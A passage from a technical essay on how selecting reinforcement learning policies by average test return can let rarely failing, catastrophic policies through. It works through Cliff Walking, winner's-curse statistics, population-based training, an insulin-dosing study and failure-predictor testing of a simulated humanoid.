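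A small example, *Cliff Walking*, makes this easy to calculate. It is part of Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, and is adapted from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. On a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, the agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the bottom-right one. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. Each step has a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff has a reward of −100 and puts the agent back at the start.

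The shortest route runs along the edge. The agent goes up one square, right eleven and down one, which takes 13 steps and gives a return of −13. The most cautious route follows the top row, going up three, right eleven and down three, for 17 steps and a return of −17. If every move goes where the agent intends, the edge route is safe and returns four points more.

Now suppose that the agent slips downwards on one step in 200. On the top row, a slip wastes two steps. On the edge route, ten of the steps are directly above the cliff, so about 5% of crossings include a fall. Each fall lowers the return by a little over 106 points, 100 for the fall itself and the rest for the steps the agent has to repeat. The true means are now about −18.5 for the edge route and −17.1 for the top row, so the top row is better. But in a test of five episodes, the edge route has no falls 78% of the time, and whenever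 it has none, it has the higher average. With 20 episodes, it still has the higher average 37% of the time.

For an engineer who wants the highest mean, the edge is the right choice if slips are rarer than roughly one step in 265, because the four points it saves on every crossing then outweigh the occasional fall. Very frequent slips are easy to detect in testing. In Gymnasium's optional slippery version, which is off by default, each move goes in the intended direction or one of the two perpendicular ones with equal probability, according to *Toy Text*, the documentation for EnvPool, a library that reimplements these environments. An agent walking right along the edge would then fall on a third of its steps, and a single test episode would almost certainly reveal the problem. The average misleads when slips are common enough to make the edge the worse choice but rare enough that the test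 episodes may not include one.

Two classic learning algorithms differ on this choice. With random exploratory moves 10% of the time, Q-learning learns the route along the edge, because it estimates the value of each action as if the agent will act perfectly afterwards. Sarsa's estimates account for the exploratory moves, so it learns a longer, safer path. The Q-learning agent sometimes falls off during training, so its average reward is lower than Sarsa's. If both are tested with exploration turned off, Q-learning has the higher return. Which result is more useful depends on whether the agent will ever make a wrong move in use.

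### How a test can hide the tail further

So far the engineer's test episodes have been a fair sample of what the robot will meet. Often they aren't, and then even a very long test can miss the catastrophe. The formal definition of a policy's true mean shows where the differences can arise. Echevarrieta and colleagues write it, in slightly different notation, as

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim p_I}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (s_0, \pi, p)}\left[\,r(\tau)\,\right],$$

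where $s_0$ is the starting state, $p_I$ the distribution of starting states, $p$ the environment's rule for what happens after each action, and $r(\tau)$ the return of the episode $\tau$, which a step limit can cut short. If the engineer changes the starting states, the randomness of the actions or the step limit, she is estimating a different number. More episodes will bring her closer to that number, which may not be the one she needs.

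#### Action noise

Many engineers turn off a policy's random exploratory moves for evaluation, as Stable-Baselines3 does by default. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, also trains with exploration noise and then tests each checkpoint in 100 scenarios without the noise.

Turning the noise off can greatly improve a policy's results. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (Yi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for one set of humanoid walking policies, the average return was below 20 with the noise on and above 32 with it off. The success rate of some object-handling policies rose from around 10% to over 70%. On a two-and-a-half-minute dance, in the setting with the fewest computation steps per action, turning the noise off raised the average return from 34.7 to 45.1 and cut the reported spread from 55.0 to 27.4.

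Yi and colleagues had good reason to test their policies without noise, since they also turned it off when they deployed them on real robots. In the dance test they kept other disturbances, including random pushes and changes in the simulated physics. Removing the noise is dangerous when nothing replaces it. A noise-free test of Cliff Walking gives −13 for the edge route every time, however many episodes the engineer runs. Real robots have worn joints, delayed signals and slippery floors, and exploration noise is sometimes the only thing in a simulator that resembles these problems.

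Removing the randomness from a policy's actions can lower its average return. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, tested the same trained policies with and without randomness in their choice of actions on ProcGen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels. In a game called Miner, the average return on new levels was 5.93 with the randomness and 0.60 without it, below the 1.17 from pressing buttons at random. This is plausibly because an agent that always takes its preferred action can repeat the same mistake until time runs out. In Fruitbot, the average was higher without the randomness, at 25.79 compared with 22.89. Keshari also examined the code of twelve earlier ProcGen projects. Eleven tested agents on new levels, and all eleven kept the randomness for the kind of policy discussed here, most without ever making an explicit choice about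 it. A policy with the randomness and one without it are effectively different policies, so the engineer should test the one she intends to deploy.

#### Short episodes

If the knee is equally likely to lock at every step, the chance of seeing it lock depends on the total number of steps. Suppose the chance per step is one in a million. A hundred episodes of 1,000 steps then have a 9.5% chance of including a locked knee, while a hundred episodes of 100 steps have a 1% chance. The engineer could make up the difference by running ten times as many short episodes.

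She can't do that if the danger builds up over time. A motor that overheats after ten minutes will never overheat in a one-minute episode, however many she runs, because each episode starts with a cool motor. The same applies to small errors that accumulate, such as a robot drifting slowly towards a wall. Short episodes can also unfairly favour the risky policy, because they last long enough for it to earn the reward for its speed but end before the failure happens.

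#### Easy starting states

Some starting states are much more dangerous than others. Uesato and colleagues tested this with a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing and a simulated car that had to drive around a track without hitting a wall. The starting state was the humanoid's initial pose or the shape of the car's track. With random starting states, a typical humanoid fell once in about 110,000 episodes, and a typical car crashed once in about 1,000. The researchers then trained a separate network to predict which starting states were likely to cause failures, and ran the agents from those. The humanoid fell after about 33 episodes, and the car crashed after about 5.

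The researchers chose these situations from the same distribution of starting states that the random tests used, so they weren't artificial. The failures were concentrated in a small part of that distribution. An engineer who always starts her robot upright in the middle of a flat floor never tests that part.

Starting states that caused failures in the past are a sensible addition, but they aren't enough. Uesato and colleagues also ran the agents from all the starting states that had led to failures in training. One of the five humanoids didn't fail from any of them, although it still fell from other starting states. It had apparently learned to handle the poses that it had failed on before.

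Using the same starting states for every candidate, as Echevarrieta and colleagues did, makes comparisons fairer, but any state left out of the set goes untested for every candidate. Suppose 1% of starting states are dangerous for B, and B has a catastrophe in a tenth of the episodes that begin there, which gives the same overall rate of one in a thousand. A fixed set of 100 starting states has a 37% chance of containing no dangerous ones, and a fixed set of five has a 95% chance. If the set contains none, the engineer will never see the knee lock, however many times she runs B from those states.

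## What changes when the winner is picked from many candidates?

With only two robots, the engineer's choice depended mostly on whether the knee locked during the test. When the winner comes from a large pool, its score is also less trustworthy, because the highest of many noisy averages is usually partly due to luck. In addition, a few risky policies in the pool can be enough to make a risky winner almost certain.

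### The winner's curse

Suppose every candidate is a careful robot like policy A, with a true mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The engineer runs each one for five episodes and keeps the one with the highest average. With ten candidates, that average is typically about 107, and with a hundred it is about 111, but the winner's true mean is still 100. This tendency of the winner's score to overstate its true mean is called the *winner's curse*.

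If $K$ candidates have the same true mean $\mu$ and independent, normally distributed noise, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \bar{R}_n(\pi_i)\right] - \mu \;\le\; \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln K}.$$

To see why, let $Z_i$ be each candidate's luck, measured in standard errors. For any $t > 0$, the exponential of $t$ times the largest $Z_i$ is at most the sum of the exponentials for all $K$ candidates. Each of those has an expected value of $e^{t^2/2}$, so by Jensen's inequality the expected maximum is at most $\ln K/t + t/2$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\ln K}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2\ln K}$. It is a good guide to how the overstatement grows, but it is noticeably too high for pools of ordinary size.

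| Candidates | Exact overstatement, in standard errors | $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ | Points, 5 episodes each | Points, 100 episodes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 11.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 14.5 | 3.2 |

With five episodes per candidate, increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 1,000 adds only about three points to the overstatement, while increasing the number of episodes from five to 100 removes more than three quarters of it. The overstatement is also smaller if every candidate faces the same starting positions, because they then share much of the luck.

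The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions. If several companies bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them, the winner is usually the one that overestimated its value the most. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem for anyone who ranks options by estimated value and takes the top one. In its example, three equally good options have estimates with a standard deviation of 1, and the chosen option's true value is on average 0.85 below its estimate.

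The curse is strongest when the choice matters least. Any of three equal options is as good as the others, so the only mistake is in the number that the winner reports. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction shows what happens when the true values are further apart. With gaps of one standard deviation, the best option wins 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. With gaps of three, it wins 98% of the time and the disappointment is 0.07. (The original paper had 0.22 for the one-deviation case, because of an error in the simulation.)

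Picking the policy with the highest average evaluation return favours erratic policies, even when their true means are no better. Among ten policies with the same true mean, one whose returns have twice the standard deviation of the others' will have the highest average 24% of the time, compared with 10% if all ten were equally noisy.

### What a second set of episodes can fix

The usual solution is to choose the winner on one set of data and measure it on another. Statisticians call this *sample splitting*, and it works because the winner's luck in the selection episodes doesn't carry over to new ones. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it to measure the optimism directly. The researchers divide a set of test questions in half, choose a language model checkpoint on one half and score it on both. Any extra apparent gain on the half used for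 the choice is optimism due to selection.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) point out in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* that a selected policy's score is too high even if the evaluation is unbiased for each policy. Corrections can fix the estimate, but if the learned policy is ineffective, they don't help find an effective one.

Sample splitting can also fail when the evaluation relies on a model. Economists and hospital managers often can't test a decision policy directly, so they train a statistical model on past records to predict what would have happened under the new policy. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) reviewed 55 papers of this kind from the journal *Management Science*, and all but two evaluated their policies with such a model. Some trained one model to choose the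 policy and another, on separate data, to evaluate it.

This removes the luck from random noise, but the two models can still make the same systematic mistakes. If both are too simple in the same way, a policy that exploits the first model's errors will also score well under the second. Flexible models can have this problem too, because programmers restrain them from fitting noise. The restraint may cause little error on the past records but a lot on the unusual decisions that a new policy favours.

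To show how large the effect can be, the researchers simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, using data in which no assignment could beat a random one. With the standard method, they still estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates for the real problem range from 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't show that the real gains were zero, and the team behind one of those estimates has since established gains without relying on a predictive model.

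A robot simulator is also a model, so the same reasoning plausibly applies to it. If the simulated floor has too much grip, training and selection will both favour gaits that depend on that grip. New test episodes in the same simulator would confirm the winner's score, but the robot could still slip on a real floor.

### A few risky policies in the pool

Suppose the engineer now has 20 candidates. Eighteen are careful robots like A, and two are faster, risky robots like B. She runs each for 100 episodes and keeps the one with the highest average return.

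As before, a risky robot gets through 100 episodes without a catastrophe about 90.5% of the time. Its average is then about 105, with a standard error of 1, while the best of the 18 careful averages is typically about 101.8. A risky robot without a catastrophe therefore almost always beats all the careful ones. The engineer avoids a risky winner only if both risky robots have a catastrophe (a probability of $0.095^2$, or about 0.9%) or if a careful robot is exceptionally lucky. Although only a tenth of the pool is risky, a risky robot wins about 99% of the time.

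If the risky robots are no faster than the careful ones, a risky robot wins only about 9% of the time. This is slightly less than the risky robots' share of the pool, because a catastrophe occasionally rules one out.

| Episodes of each policy | 2 faster, risky robots among 20 | 10 faster, risky robots among 100 | 2 risky robots among 20, no faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 60% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | over 99.9% | 9% |
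| 1,000 | 60% | 99% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 26% | under 0.1% |

In both middle columns, a tenth of the robots are risky, but choosing a safe one from the larger pool is much harder. After 1,000 episodes each, most risky robots have had a catastrophe. But the larger pool has ten risky robots, so at least one has probably not had a catastrophe yet, and the rule picks that one. The engineer still gets a risky robot 99% of the time after running 100,000 episodes in total.

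Selection can favor a risky robot even when risky robots are rare. If one risky robot competes with 999 careful ones, and each is evaluated for 100 episodes, the risky one wins about 86% of the time. If it were no faster than the others, it would win about once in 1,100 selections. An engineer therefore can't assume that selection will rarely pick a risky policy just because training rarely produces one.

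In the pool of 20, the risky winner's average overstates its true mean by about 10.6 points. Half a point comes from ordinary luck, since the winner is the better of two risky averages. The other ten come from the missing catastrophe. The winner's curse formula leaves these out because the engineer's measured $\sigma$ doesn't include the catastrophe. A fresh 100-episode test would remove the half point, but nine times out of ten it would miss the catastrophe too.

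### How quickly more episodes reduce mistakes

Operations researchers have long studied how to pick the best of several simulated systems, such as factory layouts, from noisy averages. They call the problem *ranking and selection*. Glynn and Juneja (2004), in *A Large Deviations Perspective on Ordinal Optimization*, showed that for well-behaved distributions the chance of a wrong choice falls exponentially with the number of runs. For two policies with normal returns, the same standard deviation and a gap $g$ between their true means, it is roughly

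$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \approx e^{-n g^2/(4\sigma^2)}$$

when each policy runs for a large number $n$ of episodes. If A's rival were an ordinary robot five points worse, the chance of choosing it would shrink by a factor of about 2.7 every 16 episodes.

Policy B is also about five points worse than A, and its chance of being chosen also eventually shrinks exponentially, because its losses have a limit. But by the same theory, applied to B's actual distribution, that chance falls by a factor of 2.7 only about every 6,400 episodes. This is about 400 times slower than in the earlier comparison, even though the gap between the true means is almost the same.

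The normal approximation can also mislead an engineer about which candidates need more testing. Glynn and Juneja considered how to identify the worst of three systems with success rates of 92%, 99% and 99%. The best plan allocates 49% of the runs to the first system, but a plan based on normally distributed outcomes allocates 66%. For rates of 50%, 60% and 60%, the two plans are nearly identical. The researchers suggest that the normal approximation becomes more misleading as distributions become more skewed. Averaging the runs in batches first doesn't help.

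Matters are worse when extreme outcomes have no limit. A distribution has a *heavy tail* with index $\nu$ if the chance of an outcome beyond $x$ falls roughly as $x^{-\nu}$, so a smaller $\nu$ means more frequent extremes. Broadie, Han and Zeevi (2007), in *Implications of Heavy Tails on Simulation-Based Ordinal Optimization*, proved that the chance of a wrong choice then falls only as a power of the number of runs:

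$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \approx n^{-(\nu-1)}.$$

One extreme outcome can reverse the ranking only if it is about $n$ times as large as the gap between the means. A single episode produces such an outcome with probability of about $n^{-\nu}$, so the chance across $n$ episodes is about $n^{1-\nu}$. Running ten times as many episodes therefore makes a mistake about 100 times less likely when the index $\nu$ is 3, but only about three times less likely when it is 1.5.

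The value of $\nu$ in this formula is the smallest in the whole pool. In one experiment, Broadie and colleagues compared a system with an index of 3 to one with an index of 5, and mistakes became rarer at the rate for index 3. They also tried five ways of dividing the runs between the systems, from 10:90 to 90:10, and the long-run rate was always the same. A better division can still lower the chance of a mistake by a constant factor, but a single candidate with a heavy tail slows the whole comparison, and testing the others more doesn't fix that.

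Having a program choose when to stop testing doesn't avoid the problem. Some methods estimate the exponential rate from the test runs and are meant to guarantee that mistakes stay below a chosen level. Glynn and Juneja (2015), in *Ordinal optimization*, argue that such guarantees are misleading if there is no bound on how extreme an outcome can be. A real guarantee requires an assumption about the worst outcomes, and the test runs can't establish that assumption.

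### When selection happens again and again

Training often involves many selections before the final one, such as a hyperparameter search that keeps the best of 500 trials. If all the candidates were equally good and each score averaged five episodes whose returns had a standard deviation of 10, as before, the winning score would be about 13.6 points too high. Taking the best of 20 checkpoints in each trial raises the number of scores to 10,000 and the overestimate to as much as 17 points. Many search programs also choose new settings close to those that scored well, so one lucky trial can lead later trials towards mediocre settings.

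*Population-based training* makes selection part of the learning process. Many agents train in parallel, and at regular intervals the program evaluates them all. It then replaces the losers with clones of the winners and slightly changes the clones' hyperparameters, as *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) explains. This suits reinforcement learning because the best hyperparameters change as the agent improves and sees different data.

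Copying can spread a hidden fault quickly. Suppose the engineer has the same 18 careful and two risky robots, tests each for 100 episodes per round, and replaces the worst four with copies of the best four. If further training doesn't change the risky robots' speed or faulty knee, their type takes over the population in about seven rounds. By then about two robots have a catastrophe in each round of tests, but the fault remains because the program replaces them with copies of other robots that have the same knee.

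This calculation is idealised, but greedy selection also causes problems in practice. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) gives the example of the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update. Lowering it improves the score immediately, so population based training lowers it from the start, although keeping it high for longer often gives a better final result. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, reports more variable and sometimes poorer results with populations of ten or fewer, because a greedy method needs enough variety to avoid getting stuck.

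Population-based training at least tests its agents again in every round, but some evolutionary methods don't. MAP-Elites, a popular example, tries to find many good solutions that behave differently, such as robots that walk on different combinations of legs. It divides the possible behaviours into cells, keeps the best solution found for each cell and normally evaluates each solution only once. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes how a slow robot with a falsely high speed reading can replace a truly fast one. After that, only a solution with an even higher reading can replace it, so the stored scores become increasingly unrealistic.

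Robot simulations provide evidence of this. *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that MAP-Elites had a better overall score than one of the paper's own methods on the one-legged Hopper. But the solutions performed worse than their recorded scores when the researchers watched them. The paper suggests that a single good episode had been enough for some of them to enter the collection.

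The same overvaluation happens with just one parent and one offspring. *Local Performance of the (1 + 1)-ES in a Noisy Environment* analyses a method that randomly changes a solution, the parent, and keeps the new version, the offspring, if it scores better. If the method doesn't retest the parent, it systematically overvalues the parent, so the parent is harder to replace.

The checkpoint rule in Stable-Baselines3 has the same weakness, because it never retests the policy it has stored. Suppose a robot has stopped improving and the program has tested it 100 times, with five episodes per test. The best average on record will be about 11 points above the robot's true mean. A later checkpoint whose true mean is five points higher has about a one in ten chance of beating that record in its first test.

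Retesting reduces the effect of this kind of luck. Flageat, Huber and colleagues' method uses a quarter of its evaluations to retest solutions already in the collection, so a solution that did well by chance tends to lose its place. But a few retests of policy B would probably miss the catastrophe too.

### When selection adds very little

Selection optimism can also be negligible. Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues (2026), in *JAXNAVISIM*, trained policies to steer ships through the busy waters around Singapore. For their main results, they chose the checkpoint that reached its destination most often on the test data, which covered October to December. They then repeated the choice using only the October data and compared the two sets of checkpoints on November and December. Choosing on the full test data had raised the success rate by an average of 0.13 percentage points and never by more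 than 0.32.

Even that small difference may partly be real improvement, because the original choice used three months of data instead of one. When the researchers also retrained the methods that depended on an earlier choice of checkpoint, the average difference was 0.19 points and the largest was 1.15. Two methods changed order only where the gap between them was smaller than the variation between seeds.

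These results fit the formula. Pham and colleagues chose among only ten checkpoints per run and tested each on thousands of episodes. With a 90% success rate and 7,600 episodes, as in one of the regions, the standard error is about 0.34 percentage points, so picking the best of ten equal and independent candidates would overstate its success rate by about 0.5 points. They tested every checkpoint on the same episodes, which reduces the overstatement further.

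Selection also helped a lot. ReinFlow, which uses reinforcement learning to improve a policy first trained by imitation, often got worse late in training. In three of the four regions, keeping its final checkpoint instead of the selected one lowered the success rate by 11 to 22 percentage points. It also raised the collision rate, from 21% to 38% in one region and from 28% to 52% in another. The selection rule didn't count collisions, but it still rejected these checkpoints because they also reached their destinations less often.

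Checkpoint choice matters more in some other work. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) trained language models with reinforcement learning and compared several ways of choosing a checkpoint. Picking the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark scored about half a point higher than using the single best checkpoint for all of them, and 1.7 to 2.0 points higher than stopping at a fixed amount of training. Some of this gain is real, since checkpoints differ in quality. The main leads between methods remained, but several methods less than a point apart changed order.

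A small average optimism is reassuring when comparing success rates, but it is little evidence about rare catastrophes. Before the researchers added a separate safety layer, the ships' selected policies collided in roughly 20% to 50% of episodes, often enough for any reasonable test to reveal. Most methods collided about as often at their final checkpoint, so the choice of checkpoint had little to do with the collisions.

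## Have experiments shown average-based selection letting catastrophic policies through?

The locked knee and the pool of 20 robots are calculations, but two experiments, from 2018 and 2020, measured how often trained policies fail after selection. In the 2020 experiment, selecting by average return let through policies that would have killed a simulated patient in nearly a fifth of test episodes. In the 2018 experiment, half a million ordinary test episodes weren't enough to identify the safest versions of a robot. Neither experiment tested whether the highest-scoring policy in a pool is more dangerous than the rest.

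### Insulin for 30 simulated patients

People with type 1 diabetes can't produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin causes lasting damage to their health, and too much can cause coma or death. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained policies to run an insulin pump without human help.

The experiments used the UVA/Padova simulator, which models how the body absorbs and uses glucose. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts it as a substitute for animal trials. It comes with 30 virtual patients: ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Each patient has up to six meals and snacks a day, of random size at random times, and the policy gets no notice of them. Every five minutes, the policy receives the last four hours of insulin doses and slightly inaccurate glucose readings, and sets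 the next dose.

The reward is the negative of a risk score, which rises steeply as glucose moves away from a healthy level. Healthy readings are between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The score is 25 at both 70 and 280, so it treats low glucose as more dangerous than high glucose. Because the reward is always negative, a policy could increase its return by ending the episode early, which in this simulator means killing the patient. Fox and colleagues therefore subtracted 100,000 from the reward when an episode ended because glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000. This penalty is more than five times the total risk a typical policy accumulates in ten days.

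They trained a separate policy for each patient three times, with different seeds. Each training run had 300 rounds, or epochs. After each epoch they tested the current policy for ten simulated days to collect selection data, which gave them 300 checkpoints per run to choose from. They then ran the chosen checkpoint for 100 new ten-day episodes, making 9,000 test episodes across all patients and seeds. An episode counted as a catastrophic failure if glucose fell below 5 mg/dL, a level from which recovery is very unlikely. A real patient would often eat something sugary well before that point, but the simulated patients can't, so the failure rates are probably higher than in real use.

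The researchers compared three ways of choosing the checkpoint:

| Rule | Test episodes with a catastrophic failure |
|---|---|
| Keep the last checkpoint | almost half |
| Keep the checkpoint with the lowest average risk | nearly a fifth |
| Discard every checkpoint whose glucose left the range 30–1,000 mg/dL in validation, then keep the one with the lowest average risk | 0.07% |

For comparison, a conventional controller of the kind used in commercial pumps failed in 0.12% of episodes, and an idealised version of manual dosing failed in 0.26%.

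Choosing policies by average risk cut the failure rate by more than half compared with keeping the last checkpoint, but it still let through a great many policies that nobody should use.

### The warning was already in the data

The filter in the last row needed no extra episodes, because it used the same ten days of validation as the average. If a checkpoint had the lowest average risk of all 300 and also passed the filter, both rules would choose it, and its failures would count in both rows. Assuming the researchers applied both rules to the same training runs, such checkpoints caused failures in at most 0.07% of episodes, so more than 99% of the failures under the average-only rule must have come from checkpoints that had already let glucose leave the safe range during validation.

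This problem differs from the locked knee, which usually doesn't happen in the selection episodes. A filter that uses ten days of data can't remove a policy that behaved well for those ten days. Only the failures that remained after filtering, about six in 9,000 episodes, resemble policy B's.

The researchers don't specify how they scored validation runs that ended early, so we can't tell why such a clear warning didn't show up in the average. The 100,000-point penalty was part of the training reward, but they selected policies by average risk.

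If they simply averaged the readings up to the end of the run, a late death would have little effect on the average. Ten days contain 2,880 readings, so if the patient dies at the end of the tenth day, after an hour with an average risk of 300, the 12 readings from that hour add only about 1.25 points. The median risk in the tests was 6.5, and the middle half of the results ranged from 4.8 to 9.3, so a checkpoint whose patient died in validation could easily score better than one whose patient survived.

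If the validation score included the penalty, the penalty would have added about 35 points and ruled out any checkpoint that triggered it. Nearly all the dangerous checkpoints that were selected would then have had to let blood glucose fall below 30 mg/dL in validation without reaching 10, and fail only later. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the score left the penalty out. In that case, the experiment is mainly an example of a score that barely reflects the harm, and only secondarily of a test with too few episodes.

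A policy can also pass the filter while controlling glucose poorly. One virtual adolescent's glucose can stay below 1,000 mg/dL for ten days without insulin, and the policies trained from scratch on this patient learned to give no insulin. They avoided the penalty, but the patient's glucose was too high 97% of the time.

### When training lowers the average risk but adds failures

Fox and colleagues also tried a method that needed less training. They took a policy already trained on one patient and trained it for up to 50 more epochs on another patient from the same age group. Before the extra training, the transferred policies had a median risk of 10.31 and no catastrophic failures. With five epochs of extra training, 0.5% of test episodes ended in failure. When the policy could be chosen from any of the 50 epochs, the failure rate was 0.22% and the median risk had fallen to 6.83.

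The extra training therefore reduced the typical risk by about a third but introduced a rare catastrophe. Fox and colleagues suggest that the policies may have learned to dose too aggressively, and they acknowledge that their selection procedure doesn't minimise the failure rate, even with the filter. An engineer comparing average risk before and after this training would choose the later policies. That might be the right choice, since high glucose also harms people, but she wouldn't know from the averages that the training had introduced a rare catastrophe.

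This resembles the robot that walks faster but occasionally locks its knee. However, it is weak evidence about selection because it compares stages of training rather than fully trained candidates. The pattern also wasn't general, since policies trained from scratch had a slightly lower median risk (6.50) than the transferred ones and failed less often.

### Twelve years without a failure

The transferred policies failed in 20 of 9,000 test episodes, a rate of 0.22%. When the researchers looked at only the first five test seeds for each of the 90 policies, they found no failures, even though those 450 episodes covered more than 12 years of simulated time. At a rate of one failure per 450 episodes, a test of that size has about a 37% chance of containing none.

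The number of failures fell from 20 to five when test episodes lasted three days instead of ten. If failures were equally likely on every day, the first three days would include about six of the 20. Fox and colleagues take the drop as a sign that longer episodes have a higher failure rate, which is true, but mostly because longer episodes contain more days. The result is a good reason to simulate more days, but little evidence that the danger builds up within an episode.

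Later work on the same 30 patients has sometimes used shorter tests. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, tested their controller for ten days per patient. They reported no treatment failures and compared this with the 0.07% from 2020. But a controller with a failure rate of 0.07% would also get through 30 ten-day runs without a failure 98% of the time. Even one that failed in 5% of ten-day runs would get through all 30 about one time in five. The new controller, which has a separate module that stops insulin when glucose falls below 80 mg/dL, may well be safer, but a test of this length can't establish that.

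Zhao and colleagues also dealt with early termination differently, by using a reward that is never negative. A policy that kills its patient therefore loses the reward it would have collected in the rest of the episode, which removes the incentive to end episodes early without the need for a huge penalty. But an episode in their simulator lasts one day, so a death reduces the return by at most one day's reward. One death in a thousand days would lower the average return by roughly 0.1%, which an engineer comparing averages would almost certainly overlook.

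### A humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes

Failures in the insulin experiment were common enough to count in ordinary testing. The standing humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested in 2018 failed far less often, typically about once in 110,000 episodes. It had trained for up to 300,000 episodes. Its reward was proportional to the height of its head, and a fall brought a large penalty and ended the episode.

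An engineer who ran 20 selection episodes would have about one chance in 5,500 of seeing this humanoid fall. Even a test of 300,000 episodes, as many as in all of training, would include no falls about 6.5% of the time. The researchers had already picked the checkpoint with the lowest estimated failure rate from each training run, including this humanoid's, because the last checkpoint was often poor.

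The network that picked out dangerous starting poses is called a *failure predictor*. One can be trained by running the finished policy many times and recording which poses lead to falls, but a policy that hardly ever falls provides almost no examples to learn from.

Uesato and colleagues instead trained the predictor on episodes from earlier in the policy's training, when the humanoid fell much more often, especially while making random exploratory moves. The training program had already run these episodes, so the researchers didn't need to run more to get examples. For each episode, they recorded the starting pose, how far training had progressed, how much random movement there was and whether the humanoid fell. They then used the predictor to estimate how likely the finished policy was to fall from each pose.

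To search for a fall, their program drew 10,000 random poses, ran the policy only from the pose with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell. Evaluating a pose with the predictor takes much less compute than simulating an episode. Random testing took an average of 77 hours to find one fall. Training the predictor took 70 minutes, and the search using it then found a fall in about six minutes.

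The method depends on the earlier policies failing in similar ways to the finished one. If the humanoid used to fall when it started with its feet close together, the predictor will be useful as long as that pose is still the hardest for the finished policy. But it won't identify the starting poses that lead to a fall if the finished policy has developed an entirely new way of falling.

### Turning hard tests into an honest failure rate

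Testing only the hardest starting poses would greatly exaggerate how often the humanoid falls in normal use. The researchers corrected for this with *importance weights*, which make a fall count for less if its starting pose was more common in testing than in normal use.

Let $d(x)$ be how often pose $x$ normally occurs, $q(x)$ how often the test uses it, and $f(x)$ the true chance of a fall from it. Let $C$ be 1 if the humanoid falls and 0 if it doesn't. If each fall counts as $d(x)/q(x)$ falls, the expected result of one test episode is

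$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d(x)}{q(x)}\,C\right] = \int q(x)\,\frac{d(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)\,dx = \int d(x)\,f(x)\,dx,$$

which is exactly the failure rate in normal use. The test frequencies $q$ cancel out, so the estimate is unbiased whichever poses the test favours, as long as every pose that can cause a fall has some chance of being used.

The choice of $q$ affects the variance of the estimate, which depends on $\int d(x)^2 f(x)/q(x)\,dx$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this integral is smallest when $q(x)$ is proportional to $d(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. The true $f$ is unknown, so the researchers used the predictor's estimate instead. Their program draws a random pose and runs it with a probability that rises with the predicted risk. Otherwise it skips the pose and draws another.

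Suppose that 1% of poses are hard, with a one in 1,000 chance of a fall, and the rest are easy, with a one in 10 million chance. The overall failure rate is about one in 99,000. With a perfect predictor, about half of the test episodes start from hard poses, and the humanoid falls about once in every 2,000 tests. Because the test used hard poses about 50 times as often as they normally occur, each fall from a hard pose counts as about a fiftieth of a fall. A fall from an easy pose counts as about two.

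This method can work even if the predictor is inaccurate. If it overestimates every risk by the same factor, the weights cancel the error. A more serious error is predicting that a dangerous pose is safe. The test will then rarely use that pose, and a fall from it will have a very large weight. The estimate is still correct on average, but a short test will usually miss the fall and give a failure rate that is too low, just as the average return of policy B is usually too high. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they expect the predictor to overestimate more often than it underestimates because it learned from weaker policies. As a safeguard, they suggest also running ordinary tests, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

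Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took about 15,000 episodes with the predictor and about 510,000 with ordinary testing. For the simulated car, the figures were 750 and 11,000.

### Fifty checkpoints, 36 of them without a fall

Uesato and colleagues then used both methods to choose the humanoid checkpoint with the lowest estimated failure rate. The 50 candidates were spaced evenly over training, excluding the early part, when the humanoid fell often. By the end of the ordinary tests, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so they tied for first place and an engineer could only have picked one of them at random.

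Using the predictor, the researchers quickly identified the weaker checkpoints and selected one that lasted more than three times as many episodes per fall as the ordinary choice. They checked this against a separate reference test of 160,000 ordinary episodes for each checkpoint. Two checkpoints never fell in that test, and the researchers cautiously counted each as falling once in 160,000 episodes. The test also showed that the checkpoints didn't become steadily safer as training continued.

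The checkpoints here were chosen by failure rate, not by return. The result shows that ordinary testing can make most of a pool look equally safe when it isn't. If the 36 checkpoints that had no falls had been ranked by average return, their order would presumably have depended on how high they held their heads. Uesato and colleagues don't compare the checkpoints' returns with their failure rates, so it is unknown whether the tallest stance was also the least stable.

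### The missing experiment

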